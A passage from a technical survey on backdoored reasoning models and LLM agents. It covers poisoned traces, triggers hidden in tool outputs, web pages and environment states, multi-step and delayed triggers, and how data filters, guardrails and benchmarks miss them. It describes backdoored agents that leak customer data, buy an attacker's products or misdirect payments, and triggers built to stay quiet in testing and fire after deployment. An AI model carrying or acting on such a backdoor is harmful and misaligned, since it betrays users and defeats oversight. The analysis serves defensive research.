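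The split also occurs without poisoning. Foerster and colleagues cite tests in which researchers put a problematic hint in the prompt. When the hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet left the hint out of its trace 59% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 81% of the time. In the poisoning experiments, by contrast, the trace mostly contained something that didn't affect the answer.

The 14% figure may miss some of the trace's influence, so the evidence supports no more than "mostly". In some runs, the answer section returned to the original problem but copied the number that the diverted trace had reached. Such an answer doesn't count as diverted, although the poisoned trace determined its content. The paper doesn't report how often this happened. A more direct test would replace the diverted trace with a clean one in the same run, let the model write its answer again, and check whether the answer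 changed. The paper doesn't report such a test.

### Filtering the training data

Foerster and colleagues also tried to find the poisoned examples before training. They gave DeepSeek-R1 the full text of 210 ordinary s1 examples and 210 poisoned ones from each set of problems, and asked whether the question, trace and answer in each example were logically consistent.

| Examples | Flagged as inconsistent |
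|---|---|
| Ordinary s1 examples | 43.9% |
| Poisoned, math problems | 98.6% |
| Poisoned, interval problems (coding) | 63.8% |
| Poisoned, subsequence problems (coding) | 66.8% |

The filter flagged so many ordinary examples because good training data contains many mistakes and detours. A trace that tries a bad approach, abandons it and finds a better one can be useful for training, but the filter flags it as inconsistent. The coding problems were also harder to tell apart than the math problems, since solving one can be a legitimate step in solving another.

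If a developer ran this filter on the 1,000 s1 examples plus the 210 poisoned interval examples, it would flag about 439 good examples and 134 poisoned ones. Poisoned examples make up 17% of the full set and would make up 23% of the flagged examples, so the flag alone would be almost no help in deciding which examples to inspect.

The developer could instead delete everything the filter flagged. That would leave about 76 poisoned interval examples, or 25 per link. In the math experiment, doses of 20 and 30 examples per link diverted 10% and 24% of traces, so the backdoor might well survive in a weaker form. Only about three of the poisoned math problems would remain, fewer than at the dose where no traces were diverted. The filter would probably have stopped that attack, but it would also have deleted 44% of the good data. That is a heavy loss for a small, carefully chosen set like s1, though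 some developers might accept it if they distrusted the source.

The team then tried to separate harmless inconsistencies from malicious ones by having DeepSeek-R1 group them by cause. The groups included wrong calculations, contradictions and mistakes with increasing subsequences. Only a reader who already knew that the attack used subsequence problems would have a particular reason to suspect the subsequence group. Checking was also slow, at about 45 seconds per call and more than five hours for 420 examples run one after another. The filter was a single model with one general question, so these results don't rule out a better one. A narrower question, such as whether the trace ends on the problem posed, might produce fewer false alarms. But when the team used another DeepSeek model to identify which coding problem each trace was solving, the model made so many mistakes that they had to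 check almost every trace by hand.

### Two claims, two measurements

A backdoor can therefore compromise the reasoning trace without compromising the behaviour, or the behaviour without the trace. Behaviour here means the answer a question-answering model gives or the action an agent takes.

Zeng and colleagues' own attack produces the reverse of Foerster and colleagues' result, with a sound trace followed by a wrong answer. Averaged over four datasets, their triggered models gave the attacker's answer between 84% and 96% of the time, depending on the model. GPT-5 judged 93% to 98% of the triggered traces on GSM8K to be valid, almost exactly as many as without the trigger. Together with the other attacks, this fills every cell of a simple table:

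| | Answer unchanged | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Trace unchanged** | Ordinary operation | MirageBackdoor |
| **Trace changed** | BadThink on the 14-billion model; most diverted runs in Foerster and colleagues' tests | DecepChain; BoT |

The published attack success rates don't all measure the same thing. Zhu and colleagues counted empty traces, Liu and colleagues counted traces more than twice the usual length, and Zeng and colleagues counted answers that matched the attacker's target. A rate of 97% could mean that the model almost always gives a wrong answer, or that it almost always gives the right answer after a much longer trace. An evaluation needs separate rates for the trace and the behaviour, each with a matching false trigger rate, and a count of how often both are diverted in the same run. Foerster and colleagues' tables give only the separate totals, which show that at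 least 199 diverted traces had no diverted answer, but not the exact number.

The same choice affects how a detector scores. Suppose a monitor flagged all 255 diverted traces at the highest dose and nothing else. Its AUROC for detecting diverted traces would be 1.0, but at most 56 of the 255 flagged traces (22%) would have diverted answers. The same kind of monitor would flag almost none of MirageBackdoor's traces, although nearly every answer was wrong.

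Which score matters depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to keep using the model should take all 255 alarms seriously, because a trace that repeatedly switches to the wrong problem is evidence of a fault in the model, regardless of the answer. But most of those alarms would be false for the purpose of deciding whether to block a particular reply.

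## Triggers in tool outputs and environment states

An agent reads far more text than its user writes, including web pages, files, command outputs and customer records. An attacker can put a trigger in any of these observations. The trigger can also be a fact about the agent's environment, such as the date, with no fixed wording.

### Query, observation and thought attacks

Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024) introduced the usual names for these attacks in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*. They write *q* for the user's query, *o*ᵢ for the observation at step *i*, and *ta*ᵢ for the combined thought and action at that step. The last of these, *ta*ₙ, contains the final answer.

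To plant a backdoor, the attacker alters some items in the training runs. A hat marks an altered item:

| Attack | Poisoned run | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Query | *q̂*, *ta*₁ … *ta*ⱼ, *t̂a*ⱼ₊₁ … *t̂a*ₙ | In the user's query |
| Observation | *q*, *ta*₁ … *ta*ⱼ, *t̂a*ⱼ₊₁ … *t̂a*ₙ | In observation *o*ⱼ |
| Thought | *q*, *t̂a*₁ … *t̂a*ₙ₋₁, *ta*ₙ | Not specified |

In a query attack, *j* can be 0, so the agent may misbehave from its first step. In an observation attack, *j* is at least 1, because the agent has to act before it can observe anything. In a thought attack, the final answer stays correct and only the intermediate steps change. For example, an agent might send every translation job through one tool the attacker controls.

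The three names overlap because the first two describe where the trigger is and the third describes the payload. An agent that reads a trigger on a web page, leaks the user's data and then finishes the task correctly fits both the second and the third. A thought attack also isn't the same as a mid-reasoning trigger. In Yang and colleagues' example, the condition is a translation request in the query.

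### A shopping agent that prefers one brand

Yang and colleagues tested the first two attacks on WebShop, a simulated online store. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on a public set of 1,866 agent runs, 351 of them from WebShop, plus up to 50 poisoned runs. With the query backdoor, a request for a certain type of shoe made the agent search only for one brand. With the observation backdoor, the agent searched normally but bought that brand's shoes if they appeared in the results, even when others were a better match.

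| Poisoned runs | Query attack succeeded | Observation attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 7–9% |
| 5 | 37% | 17% |
| 10 | 51% | 48% |
| 20 | 73% | 49% |
| 30 | 83% | 50% |
| 40 | 100% | 78% |
| 50 | 100% | 78% |

Fifty runs made up 2.6% of the training data. The clean agents were sometimes counted as successes for the observation attack because an agent with no hidden preference can still pick the target brand.

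Yang and colleagues conclude that a model finds it harder to learn a trigger in an observation than one in a query. That may be right, but the two attacks also had different payloads. The agent with the query trigger adds a brand name to its search, so it then sees few other brands, whereas the agent with the observation trigger has to pick the brand out of a mixed list.

The query backdoor rarely fired by mistake. On 200 requests without the trigger, the backdoored agents bought the brand at most 1% of the time, and only when the user had asked for another kind of shoe. The paper gives no comparable figure for the observation backdoor.

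For the thought attack, the team trained Llama 2 7B on about 4,000 tool-use runs. Eighty of these were translation tasks, and the team varied how many of the 80 used the attacker's chosen tool. The trained agent called that tool more often when more of the 80 used it, and it completed about as many tasks as a clean agent.

The team also tried DAN, a detector that several of its members had helped build for backdoored text classifiers. It flags text on which the model's activations are unusually far from their values on clean text. At a threshold that flags 5% of clean samples, DAN missed 95–96% of the query attacks and all the observation attacks. When the team specified which step to check, which a real defender wouldn't know, DAN's AUROC on observation attacks rose from 0.62–0.65 to 0.68–0.69, but it still missed every attack. Yang and colleagues think the payload is hard to spot because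 it is a short phrase inside a long thought.

### Buttons and products as triggers

In *BadAgent*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) call a trigger *active* if the attacker types it into the agent's input and *passive* if the attacker leaves it in the environment. (Hu and colleagues use these terms differently.) They fine-tuned ChatGLM3-6B, AgentLM-7B and AgentLM-13B on three tasks. The operating-system agent had an active trigger, which made it download and run a malicious file. The other two agents had passive triggers. The web-browsing agent clicked an invisible button whenever a page contained it, and the shopping agent bought a particular product whenever the store listed it.

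The active attack succeeded 85–100% of the time, and the passive ones 91–100%. No agent showed its payload without the trigger. The test sets were small, each containing a tenth of the runs for its task, or about 35 runs for shopping. The poisoning rate is unclear because the paper gives it as 50% of the training data but lists some of the same results under 100% in another table.

At a poisoning rate of 20%, results for ChatGLM3-6B depended on the fine-tuning method. All three attacks succeeded every time with one method, but with the other, the active attack succeeded 35% of the time and the two passive attacks 86% and 91%. So a trigger in the environment, as in the passive attacks, isn't always harder to learn than one in the user's input. The action the agent has to take may matter more, since clicking a button is simpler than writing a download command.

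### When the trigger is a state

Some triggers, such as a brand name or a button, are specific things that someone could search for. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) defines a trigger more generally, as a condition *T*(*x*, *e*, *m*, *h*). Here *x* is the current input, *e* is the state of the environment, *m* is the agent's stored memory, and *h* is the harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools and permissions. The agent follows the attacker's policy when *T* = 1 and behaves normally when *T* = 0.

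A state trigger is a condition on *e*, *m* or *h* that need not correspond to any particular string. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) gives the example of a directory that includes a specific file. Matsuoka also counts signs of the time or of deployment as possible triggers. The triggers in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) include locations and network addresses. In *Stateful Agent Backdoors* (2026), the condition includes which tools the agent has in the current session. Some backdoors need several triggers in a fixed order, as in *Chain-of-Trigger* (2025).

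Information about the state still reaches the model only as text, such as a date in its system prompt, a log file or a document's timestamp. But a condition such as "any day after 1 March" matches an unlimited number of ordinary strings, so a filter can't catch it by blocking known trigger phrases. One of Huang and colleagues' triggers covers a range of 65,536 network addresses.

### Three routes into an agent

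Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested three routes by which such a backdoor could get into an agent that a careful company had trained for itself. They used two benchmarks: τ-Bench, where the agent handles customer-service requests with tools, and WebArena, where it works through a web browser. In the main experiments, the triggered agent sent private information, such as the customer's details or the user's goal, to an outside server and could then carry on with its task.

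The attacker contributes training runs in which a harmless-looking notice in a tool's output, or a hidden element on a web page, comes just before the leak. On τ-Bench, adding 40 poisoned runs to about 4,000 clean ones had no effect, while adding 80 gave the attack a success rate of 1% and adding 100 gave 97%. On WebArena, 225 poisoned examples were the fewest that had any effect, and 454, or 1% of the data, gave a success rate of 99%. With 200 poisoned runs on τ-Bench, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on Qwen2.5-3B and almost every time on the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions.

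The trigger worked better when it looked natural. At a 5% poisoning rate on WebArena, the attack succeeded 98% of the time with a 100-token trigger of ordinary prose, compared with 8% for one of the same length made of random-looking identifiers. Screening data for random-looking strings would therefore catch the less effective version of the attack.

**Supplying the model.** The developer downloads a model that already has the backdoor and fine-tunes it on clean data. After thousands of clean examples, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time on τ-Bench and every time on WebArena. In a related test, the team trained a poisoned 7-billion-parameter agent with reinforcement learning that rewarded only completed tasks. Its task success rose from 35% to 45%, while its attack success rate stayed above 99%. This training did not penalize leaking data, because an agent that leaked data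 and then finished the task still got the full reward.

The team tried to detect these backdoors with Watch the Weights, which finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed a model's weights and flags runs whose activations align unusually strongly with them. It flagged every triggered run, but also 97% of the harmless τ-Bench tasks and all of the harmless WebArena ones, because the clean data used to set its thresholds didn't match the tasks closely enough. On τ-Bench, for example, that data was mostly general tool-use examples, so ordinary airline bookings looked abnormal.

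**Poisoning the environment.** Many developers record a strong "teacher" model using websites and tools, then train a smaller model on those runs. An attacker who controls a page can hide an instruction on it. If the teacher obeys, its mistake enters the training set without the attacker needing access to the data. On WebArena, copies of Llama 3.1 70B explored the sites, labelled the recorded runs and discarded the poor ones, but 1,242 poisoned examples remained, 2.3% of the total. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the result, leaked data in 92% of triggered tasks. On τ-Bench, 200 poisoned runs made Qwen2.5-7B leak data every time.

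### Backdoor or prompt injection?

In the environment-poisoning tests, the text that triggered the trained agent was the same instruction that had worked on the teacher. Boisvert and colleagues therefore ask whether this is just prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions planted in something it reads. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) treats "indirect prompt injection" as another name for agent backdoors. The remedies differ, however, because replacing the model removes a backdoor in its weights but leaves a malicious web page in place.

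Comparing the model with a clean copy, as suggested earlier, can distinguish a weight backdoor from a context attack. In this *clean-copy test*, the tester stops the agent just after the suspicious observation, gives the clean copy the entire record, including the system prompt and the list of tools, and samples the next action many times from each model. Similar rates of misbehaviour suggest that the text is the cause, while a large gap suggests that the weights are. The test compares the next action rather than whole runs because two agents that act differently soon see different observations.

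None of the three studies ran the test in quite this form, but all of them report how often a model without the backdoor showed the payload:

| Study and trigger | Backdoored model | Model without the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: button or product | 91–100% | 0% |
| Yang and colleagues: brand in search results | 78% | 7–9% |
| Boisvert and colleagues: instruction in a tool's output (τ-Bench) | 100% | 17% |
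| Boisvert and colleagues: instruction on a web page (WebArena) | 92% | 41% |

Suppose an agent lists a directory, sees a file called "budget.csv", and deletes everything. The file name contains no instruction, so if a clean copy of the model continues the task in every sample, the cause must be in the suspect model's weights. The tester should then rename the file and run the suspect model again. If the deletions stop, the name was part of the trigger. If they continue, either the trigger is something else in the record, such as the date, or the model deletes files without a trigger.

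A web page that contains an instruction is harder to judge, because a clean model may well obey it. On WebArena, the clean model obeyed the planted text in 41% of tasks, and training raised this to 92%, so both the text and the training contributed. The training could have taught the agent to obey that particular text, which would be a backdoor, or to obey planted instructions in general, which would be a broader weakness with no specific trigger. Giving both models a page with an unrelated instruction would help distinguish these explanations. Boisvert and colleagues tested only the original text, and their conclusion, that an attacker can make agents more vulnerable to prompt injection, fits either one.

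The tester can also delete only the instruction from the page and see whether the suspect model still leaks data without it. This check is essential if the clean copy obeys the instruction every time, because the suspect model then can't leak more often than the clean copy when the instruction is present. Boisvert and colleagues describe an attack that could include a harmless trigger beside the instruction, and that trigger could work alone after training. In their experiments, however, the instruction itself was the trigger.

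The result also depends on the clean copy, which should ideally have had the same training as the suspect model without the poisoned examples. Yang and colleagues trained such a model, and it chose the brand 7% of the time. Boisvert and colleagues instead used the small model before fine-tuning, when it completed only 0.6% of WebArena tasks, compared with 16% afterwards. An agent that can barely use a browser may also fail to carry out a malicious instruction, so the 41% could be too low.

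Someone who has downloaded a model from a stranger often has no clean copy. A different model of similar ability is a reasonable substitute in the file-name case, since no competent agent should delete a directory because of a file's name, but it works poorly when the page contains an instruction, because models differ in how readily they obey instructions.

### Guardrail models

Boisvert and colleagues also tested guardrail models, which are language models trained to flag unsafe text. A developer could use them to screen training data in the first and third routes. Each cell gives the share of poisoned examples caught, then the share of clean examples flagged by mistake.

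| Guardrail | WebArena, supplied data | WebArena, poisoned pages | τ-Bench, supplied data | τ-Bench, poisoned tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% / 0.6% | 69.3% / 0% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.2% | 0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% / 9.3% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

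Only AprielGuard did much better than chance, and only on the poisoned web pages, which contained an explicit instruction to the agent. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the clean τ-Bench data because those customer-service records contain many addresses and card numbers.

The team argues that even the best of these filters would leave enough poisoned data for the attack to work. This is plausible for τ-Bench, where GPT-OSS-Safeguard would leave 158 of the 200 poisoned runs and 100 were enough in the supplied-data test. The argument is weaker for WebArena. AprielGuard would leave about 380 of the 1,242 examples, which is between the 225 that barely worked and the 454 that nearly always worked. Those two thresholds also come from a different attack.

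The team tested two run-time guardrails, Granite Guardian and LlamaFirewall, which checked each observation and action and ended the task if either looked malicious. On τ-Bench, the main 7-billion-parameter agents still leaked data every time with either guardrail. On WebArena, LlamaFirewall lowered the success rate of the supplied-data attack from 100% to 94% and that of the poisoned-page attack from 92% to 85%. Granite Guardian lowered the success rate of the supplied-data attack to 95% and made no real difference to the poisoned-page attack.

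The filters in use checked for jailbreaks, insecure code, hidden characters and harmful or unethical content. A tool call that sends a customer's address to a server need not resemble any of these, and whether it is wrong depends on what the customer asked for. Boisvert and colleagues conclude that a defence has to consider the whole interaction. A list of servers to which the agent may send data would be much simpler and might have worked better against this payload, but the researchers point out that an attacker could then choose another, such as deleting data or changing permissions.

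### Why ordinary evaluation misses these triggers

When a trigger occurs mid-reasoning, a tester can ask the same question again, which may produce a different trace. Repetition is much less useful when the trigger is in the environment, because a benchmark usually serves the same pages, files and tool outputs each time. Suppose 1% of possible environments contain the trigger and the attack then succeeds 78% of the time. A hundred runs in a hundred different environments have about a 54% chance of showing the payload at least once. A hundred runs in one fixed environment have at most a 1% chance, because there is a 99% chance that every run lacks the trigger.

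Testers write the prompts but seldom vary the tool outputs or the environment's state. Although Yang and colleagues knew the trigger, they had to select test requests for which a normal search would return the target brand, because other requests could not have set off the backdoor. Huang and colleagues warn that a backdoor may go undetected if its trigger conditions never occur during testing. Matsuoka adds that testing a model in a chat window can't establish how it will behave in a different harness, which may give it tools, permissions and memory that the chat window lacks.

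A test environment also tends to differ from real use in consistent ways. For example, it may have nearly empty directories, invented customers and a clock set to a fixed date. An attacker can use any of these differences as the backdoor's trigger, so that the agent behaves well during testing and misbehaves only after deployment.

Even when a trigger appears, benchmark scores may not reveal it, because they mostly measure whether the agent finished the task. On τ-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B completed 23% of tasks before fine-tuning, 42% after clean fine-tuning, and 35–39% after poisoned fine-tuning. Boisvert and colleagues describe the backdoored agents as matching the clean ones. The backdoored agents scored slightly lower, but the gap is small enough to be partly noise. A developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned data would have no clean version to compare against and would see only a large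 improvement.

Testers could check for simple state triggers by varying the environment. Ten on-or-off conditions, such as whether the agent has network access or whether the date is past a certain point, have 1,024 combinations. Six well-chosen set-ups are enough to cover every combination of any two conditions, so a tester could check for triggers that depend on only one or two of them without trying all 1,024. This only works for conditions the tester has thought to list, and a tester is unlikely to list one particular product in a shop's catalogue.

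## Triggers and harm spread over many steps

Most of the backdoored agents described so far misbehave as soon as they read the trigger. But an agent may work for many steps, and an attacker can spread the trigger, the payload or both across those steps.

### Three patterns

A "multi-step" backdoor can mean any of three things. An *ordered trigger* consists of several events that have to happen in sequence. A *multi-action payload* is harm that takes several actions to carry out. A *delay* is a gap between the end of the trigger and the start of the payload. Imagine an agent that pays a company's invoices, with a different backdoor in each row:

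| Pattern | Trigger | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered trigger | An invoice from a certain supplier (step 2), then an empty approvals folder (step 5) | Pays the invoice twice (step 6) |
| Multi-action payload | The supplier's invoice (step 2) | Adds a new payee (step 3), raises the payment limit (step 4), pays the new payee (step 5) |
| Delay | The supplier's invoice (step 2) | Handles other invoices correctly (steps 3–19), then pays one into the wrong account (step 20) |

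In the first run, the empty folder has no effect by itself, and the two events have no effect in the opposite order. In the second, each action could be normal accounting work, and only the combination is suspicious. In the third, someone who checks the agent's behaviour after the invoice arrives sees 17 steps of correct work.

If the observation at step *s* completes the trigger and the payload starts with the action at step *b*, the delay is *b* − *s* − 1 steps. The delay is 17 steps in the third run and zero in the other two.

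It can be hard to tell a delay from an ordered trigger, because something must make the agent act at step 20 and not at step 12. If the agent waits for the last invoice in the queue, then reaching the end of the queue is a second event, and the backdoor has an ordered trigger with no delay. A tester could check this by changing the length of the queue and seeing whether the bad payment moves with it.

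A backdoor can also act late without any early event. *Turn-Based Structural Triggers* (2026) describes backdoors that fire at a chosen turn of a conversation, whatever the user writes. In one test in *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the length-triggered attack from the first section, an ordinary conversation sets off the backdoor just by growing longer. In conversations of more than 700 tokens, the model made a tool call that leaked the conversation history 75.0% of the time. In both attacks, the trigger is complete only when the model is about to act, so a tester who looks for an earlier triggering event won't find one.

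Triggers with several parts predate agent backdoors. *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models* (2024) spread triggers over several of the user's messages. In *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2024) built a backdoor that fires only when all its triggers are present, and tested it with three triggers.

### How an early event stays active

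An agent can react to something it read many steps earlier without a hidden memory, because each action depends on *h*ₜ, the whole record of the run so far. The supplier's invoice arrives as *o*₂, becomes part of *h*₃, and is still there in *h*₂₀ unless something removes it. The weights only have to encode a rule, such as "if this supplier's invoice is in the record and the next action is a payment, change the account".

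The same goes for text that the agent produces or looks up. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) is a framework for studying these attacks. In it, plans, retrieved memories and tool results go back into the agent's context or state, where they influence the next step.

Ordinary fine-tuning also teaches a model to use the whole record. *Kerkoporta* (2026), which plants backdoors in coding agents, describes the usual method, in which the model learns to reproduce each of its own turns given everything that came before. This includes tool results, which the model doesn't learn to write. Teaching a rule that links an early tool result to a much later action therefore requires no special form of training. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* defines the attack so that the attacker can put the malicious action at any intermediate step.

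Software that runs agents often shortens a long record by deleting or summarising old observations, but those observations can still affect later steps. Suppose the agent reads the invoice at step 2 and writes "use the new account details for this supplier" in its plan. If the software deletes the invoice at step 10, the plan still leads to the wrong payment at step 20. An investigator needs a complete log of the run, because the context from step 20 contains the plan but not the invoice that caused it.

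With that log, a tester can repeat step 20 without the invoice, the plan or both to find out which text matters. This won't catch effects outside the record, such as a file the agent changed at step 3 and will read again later.

### Chain-of-Trigger

*Chain-of-Trigger*, published in October 2025, combines an ordered trigger with a multi-action payload. In WebShop, the simulated store from the previous section, the payload is to buy the most expensive item instead of the one the user wanted. The first trigger is a rare token in the user's request, which makes the agent take its first malicious action. The resulting page contains the second trigger, and the next page contains the third. The team also trained the agent to abandon the malicious sequence with a *rollback* action whenever a trigger is missing or out of order.

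The team tested four text models on 393 runs and reported the attack success rate for each step. The last column is the product of the three rates, which is the chance of completing the chain if the steps are independent.

| Model | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AgentEvol-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99% | 98% | 95% | 92% |
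| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 95% | 100% | 95% |

The paper's headline rates of 97% to 100% are averages over the steps, so they slightly overstate how often the weaker two would complete every step. The gap would be larger in a longer chain. At 97% per step, an agent would complete all of twenty steps only 54% of the time.

The average false trigger rate, measured on runs with none or only some of the triggers, rounded to zero for all four models. The highest single rate was 4%, when AgentLM-7B received only the third trigger. But in a variant with a different first trigger and target, AgentLM-7B took the third malicious action in 20% of runs where the third trigger was missing. When the second trigger was missing, Llama 3.1 8B never showed the payload, but it rolled back only 57% of the time and did something else in the other runs. A partial trigger can therefore cause odd behaviour that a tester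 might notice.

The team also attacked a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One table gives a success rate of 100% for its third step and another gives 75%. The first table's figures for this model are identical to AgentLM-7B's, so they may have been copied by mistake.

This chain is easier to set off than three unrelated events would be. The team chose the second and third triggers from what appeared along the path to the target product, so the agent's own malicious actions lead it to them. If three independent events each occurred in 1% of runs, all three would occur in one run in a million, and in the right order in one in six million. With this chain, a tester only has to find the first trigger, which produces a malicious action almost every time. A filter on user requests might catch the first trigger if it is a rare token, but a variant that used an ordinary word instead worked just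 as well.

### Better scores from a backdoored agent

The paper also claims that the backdoor makes agents more robust to distraction. The team compared each original model with a version fine-tuned on clean data and a backdoored version. They tested all three in the normal shop, in a shop whose first page came back empty, and in one that sometimes returned a random page. Each cell gives the share of tasks completed by the original, clean and backdoored versions, in that order.

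| Model | Normal shop | First page empty | Random pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-7B | 38 / 56 / 68% | 0 / 59 / 61% | 26 / 39 / 47% |
| AgentEvol-7B | 80 / 78 / 80% | 0 / 55 / 78% | 58 / 55 / 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 / 6 / 3% | 0 / 0 / 0% | 0 / 4 / 2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 / 18 / 10% | 1 / 22 / 10% | 1 / 8 / 7% |

The backdoored versions outperformed the clean ones only for AgentLM-7B and AgentEvol-7B, which had already been trained on WebShop. The other two models did no better than their clean versions, and usually did worse.

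Even for the first two models, the results with random pages mostly don't measure resistance to distraction. An appendix separates the runs in which a random page appeared, and the percentages imply about 56 such runs for each model. The clean versions completed none of them, while the backdoored AgentLM-7B completed one and the backdoored AgentEvol-7B about five. Most of the backdoored AgentLM-7B's eight-point lead came from runs with no random page, where it did better at the ordinary shopping task. The clearest gain in robustness was AgentEvol-7B's when the first page was empty, from 55% for the clean version to 78% for the backdoored one.

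The team attributes the improvement to broken sequences in the poisoned data, which teach the agent to recover when a page isn't what it expected. This is plausible, but it would mean that the improvement comes from the rollback examples rather than the backdoor. The paper doesn't report results for a model trained on the rollback examples without the malicious ones, and such a model might do equally well.

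A customer choosing between the two fine-tuned versions of AgentLM-7B by their scores would pick the backdoored one. A benchmark without triggers measures only the agent's normal behaviour, and an attacker who controls the training can improve that behaviour separately from the backdoor. A low score isn't a reliable warning either, since the clean version scored higher for Qwen3-8B but lower for AgentLM-7B.

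Stress tests that feed an agent empty or random pages to provoke hidden behaviour can mislead in the same way. These pages lack the triggers, so they don't set off the chain, and the agent may handle them well because of recovery skills it learned from the poisoned data.

### Longer traces, later harm

A trigger can also take effect over the course of a long reasoning trace, even though the model receives no new observations while it writes. *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the extra reasoning helps the model notice the trigger and ignore it. (The *DarkMind* paper is by a different Guo and a different Shi.) RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. In the paper's attack, the trigger is a long instruction in the prompt, and the payload is compliance with a harmful request.

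The team tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which means that it learned from the larger model's output. On the version backdoored through mathematics problems, the attack succeeded slightly more often as the traces grew:

| Length of trace | Share of traces | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Under 500 tokens | 24% | 83.0% |
| 500–1,500 tokens | 55% | 85.5% |
| Over 1,500 tokens | 21% | 87.0% |

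A rise of four percentage points in one small model, with no margin of error, is too little evidence for Guo and colleagues' conclusion that longer reasoning "amplifies the attack". The three rates also average to 85.2%, while the paper gives 84.2% for the same test. The attack's success could also be what makes the reasoning longer, because a model that refuses a request tends to stop writing sooner than one that complies. Still, the results are evidence against the hope that longer reasoning would neutralise the trigger, at least in this model.

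These rates count a request as a success if any of eight sampled replies is harmful. If every request were equally likely to succeed, 84.2% would mean that about 21% of individual replies were harmful, and the unmodified model's 22.5% would mean about 3%. Requests vary, so these figures are rough, but the chance of harm in a single reply could be far below 87%.

The harmful text came at the end of the long traces, after much legitimate reasoning. A check that reads only the start of an output, for example to see whether the model begins with a refusal, could therefore miss it. More than three-quarters of the traces were at least 500 tokens long, so a check that stopped at 500 would probably miss the harmful text in most successful attacks. Cutting outputs short would remove harmful text at the end, although the team lists this as another defence that would fail. It would also remove the end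 of every long, legitimate reply.

A check therefore has to continue until the model stops generating text. For an agent, it also has to produce a result before each action takes effect, because an action such as a payment may be impossible to undo.

### How long were the tests?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from short tasks. The chain in *Chain-of-Trigger* has three steps. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) also uses WebShop, with a Qwen3-4B agent and a limit of 15 turns per task. Its payload is three fixed actions, but it measures success by the first action alone, so it doesn't show how often the agent would complete the purchase. Zhang and colleagues say their two-turn tests don't show whether the trigger word would still work after a longer gap.

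Tests of backdoors in software engineering agents are closer to real work. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) uses SWE-agent, a system that lets a model edit and run code, and measures ordinary ability on 300 bug-fixing tasks. But it measures attack success on *prefixes*, the opening parts of recorded runs with the trigger included. This tests whether a model reacts to a trigger in a realistic record, but not whether an agent working alone would reach the trigger or finish a long payload.

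The longest delay in these studies is in a much simpler system. In *Delayed Backdoor Attacks*, Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that existing detectors share an "immediacy assumption" that a backdoor changes behaviour as soon as its trigger appears. They added a counter to BERT, an older language model, which they used to classify short texts. The backdoor stayed almost entirely inactive until about 500 inputs had contained the trigger, so a tester who tried the right trigger a hundred times would have seen nothing wrong. After that, it succeeded 98.7% to 100% of the time on four datasets. The settings printed in the paper would produce no delay at all, apparently because of a misprint.

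However, that counter is extra code attached to the model, and it normally resets when someone reloads the model. The result doesn't show that a language model could learn to wait that long from training alone. An agent that keeps notes between runs could in principle store a count there, but anyone who read the notes could see it.

Work from 2025 and 2026 doesn't seem to directly test how the delay between trigger and harm affects a backdoor. Such a test would put the trigger at step 2 of a live run, vary the number of ordinary steps before the agent can do any harm, and count how often the payload still appears. The payload might appear less often in longer runs, because a longer record could weaken the trigger's influence or the software could delete the trigger from the record. It might also appear more often, because the agent has more opportunities to act on the trigger.

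## What it would take for a single-turn detector to transfer

Most backdoor detectors come from work on models that read one input and produce one output, but an agent may take fifty steps before it does any harm. There are good arguments for and against expecting the older detectors to work on agents, and which are stronger depends partly on what "transfer" means.

### Four grades of transfer

Suppose a detector gives each case a suspicion score and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Someone has tuned it on single-turn conversations and now wants to use it on an agent. There are four ways it might work, starting with the most convenient:

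- It works *unchanged*, with the same settings, at every step.
- It works with a *new threshold*. The scores still separate triggered cases from clean ones, but the old cut-off is in the wrong place.
- It works after *retraining*. The method carries over, but the defender has to fit it again on data from agents.
- It works only once it scores *trajectories*, so that it judges a run as a whole and not one output at a time.

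A detector with a good AUROC on new inputs may still need a new threshold, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If longer inputs halved every score in the first section's example, the AUROC would still be 0.89, but a threshold of 0.65, which used to catch two of the three triggered runs, would catch none. In *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues (2026) saw this happen when they moved a detector from one set of tools to another. It had an AUROC of 0.86 on the new tools but caught practically none of the attacks.

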